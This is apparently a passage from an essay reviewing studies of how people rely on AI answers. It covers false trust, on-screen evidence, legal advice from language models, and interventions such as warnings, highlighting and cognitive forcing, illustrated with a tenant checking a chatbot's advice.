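Palod and colleagues asked people to judge answers to difficult science and maths problems and to say whether each explanation had helped. Participants who saw the model's full reasoning found it helpful for 57% of the answers. They accepted 87% of those answers but judged only 56% of them correctly. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. The group had only 25 people, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that feeling helped by an explanation is a poor reason to believe it.

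Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their figures show that it was lower among people who saw explanations, although they report that explanations increased it. False trust was 47.3% among people who saw the answer alone, 43.9% among those who also saw a one-sided case for it, and 40.9% among those who saw arguments for and against.

The one-sided case led people to accept more wrong answers, but it led them to accept even more right ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong. People who behave very differently can also have the same false-trust rate. If four of eight answers are wrong, someone who accepts all eight has a rate of 50%, and so does someone who accepts only one right answer and one wrong one.

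### When the evidence is on the same screen

People check answers much more when checking is easy and the task calls for it. In an online experiment, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026, *Show me the evidence*) asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. A small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave a verdict on each claim, and half its verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to reveal two supporting documents on the same page before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research.

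In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a much wider gap than in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

The evidence probably helped, but every participant could open it, so the experiment can't show how much. Participants also gave up nothing by choosing "do more research", whereas the tenant might have to miss a morning's work. And the instructions made judging the AI the purpose of the task, but people who ask a chatbot a question usually just want the answer.

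Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Neither significantly changed how often people used right or wrong verdicts. But participants who saw an explanation were less likely to open all the documents (55% and 57% in the two groups, compared with 83% of those without one). This did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and most people still opened at least some of them.

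The researchers left out the names of the sources, and participants complained that this made the evidence hard to trust. Some instead trusted documents more if they contained statistics, although unreliable sources can include statistics too. The documents were easier to assess than a housing statute would be.

### Advice from a lawyer or a model

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey in which 45% of participants said they would be likely to use language models for legal advice. The figure was 58% for tenancy law and 25% for civil disputes.

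In their own experiments, the researchers tested whether people would act on such advice. In the first, 100 UK residents read advice on traffic, planning and property law, some written by a lawyer and some by a language model, and rated their willingness to act on it from 1 to 9. The researchers told half of them who had written each piece. The other half were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyer's, and a second experiment with 78 people found the same.

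These participants saw no label, so their preference was based on the text. In one example, a neighbour seems about to demolish his house without permission. The lawyer begins by explaining that demolition requires planning permission and that going ahead without it can lead to enforcement action. The model's answer begins by calling unauthorised demolition illegal, then describes the penalty. A worried reader may find the model's answer more useful, whether or not it describes the law more accurately.

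Telling people whether advice came from a human or an AI can change how they react to it, though not always in the same direction. Schneiders and colleagues cite a study of 1,183 people who preferred a human doctor to one assisted by AI, and preferred both to AI alone. Other research they cite found that people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm. So we can't infer from people's preferences in a blind test whom they would choose to consult.

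In a third experiment, 110 people did better than chance at telling which advice came from the model. They could therefore detect some difference in style, but participants in the earlier experiments had not treated it as a reason for caution. None of the three experiments tested whether people preferred the more accurate advice. Rating advice is also easier than acting on it, so the tenant might give the chatbot's letter an 8 and still hesitate to send it.

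### Warnings, highlighting and answering first

In the survey about ChatGPT, 16% of participants wanted clearer warnings that answers might be wrong. But Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims.

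Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions on two tasks. On questions from the American law school admission test, only a disclaimer that stayed on the screen significantly improved appropriate reliance, and it reduced both overreliance and underreliance. On the second task, estimating numbers, none of the three significantly improved appropriate reliance.

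Another of their interventions highlighted the parts of an answer that the model was uncertain about. On the law school questions, highlighting helped people keep their own right answers when the model was wrong. They also seemed less willing to adopt the model's answer when it was right, though that drop was not statistically significant. On the estimation task, highlighting made people significantly less likely to move most or all of the way to the model's number when they should have.

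The third intervention gave advice that implied an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out themselves. On the law school questions, this had much the same effect as highlighting.

A related method, cognitive forcing, requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In an experiment on nutrition decisions published in 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that it could reduce overreliance. It makes most sense for people who know something about the subject. If the tenant has to guess whether her notice is valid before she reads the chatbot's answer, she may become attached to a guess that is no better than chance. Many people in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment similarly stuck to their wrong answers.

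### Relying less without choosing better

An intervention can reduce overreliance just by making people reject more answers, right and wrong alike. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user accepts every answer, including the 20 wrong ones. If a warning makes her reject ten answers at random, she will on average rely on 18 wrong answers instead of 20, but she will also reject eight right ones.

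A study that counted only the wrong answers she accepted would report a 10% improvement. Now suppose the warning had instead described the chatbot's weak spots, and eight of the ten answers she rejected were wrong. She would accept 12 wrong answers and reject two right ones. In both cases she relies on the chatbot for 90 answers, but in the second she has learned something about which ones to doubt.

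In this example, rejecting answers at random would help her only if acting on a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as acting on a right one did good. She would then need more than an 80% chance that an answer was right before acting on it, and she would do better to act on none of the 100 without checking.

Blanchard and colleagues report that telling people where an AI system tends to fail helped them detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately across three kinds of task, though they consider the evidence limited. Someone would have to test the tenant's chatbot to find out where it fails before the tenant could be told.

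### What an explanation has to make possible

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Understanding the AI's reasoning is not enough, because a person can follow every step without being able to tell whether the steps are true. Fok and Weld think explanations often disappoint because most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes.

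The theory fits much of the evidence. The explanation about Brazil let people test its answer by dividing one number by another. Most of Theta's other explanations supplied facts that participants could test only by opening a link, and people became more likely to agree with the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Warren and colleagues' participants could compare each verdict with documents, and they were far more selective about which verdicts they accepted.

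But people can benefit from other kinds of help even when they can't verify an answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, a phrase such as "I am not sure" helped people judge which answers to doubt, although it gave them nothing to check. This is consistent with Fok and Weld, whose claim is about explanations. Such phrases are useful only if they reflect the model's actual chance of being right, and users can't assume that they do in the chatbots they have.

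A better-written explanation is therefore unlikely to help someone who can't check the answer very much, and it may make her too confident. The tenant can test an explanation that depends on counting days, but not one that depends on whether her landlord "lives" in the building, however detailed it is.
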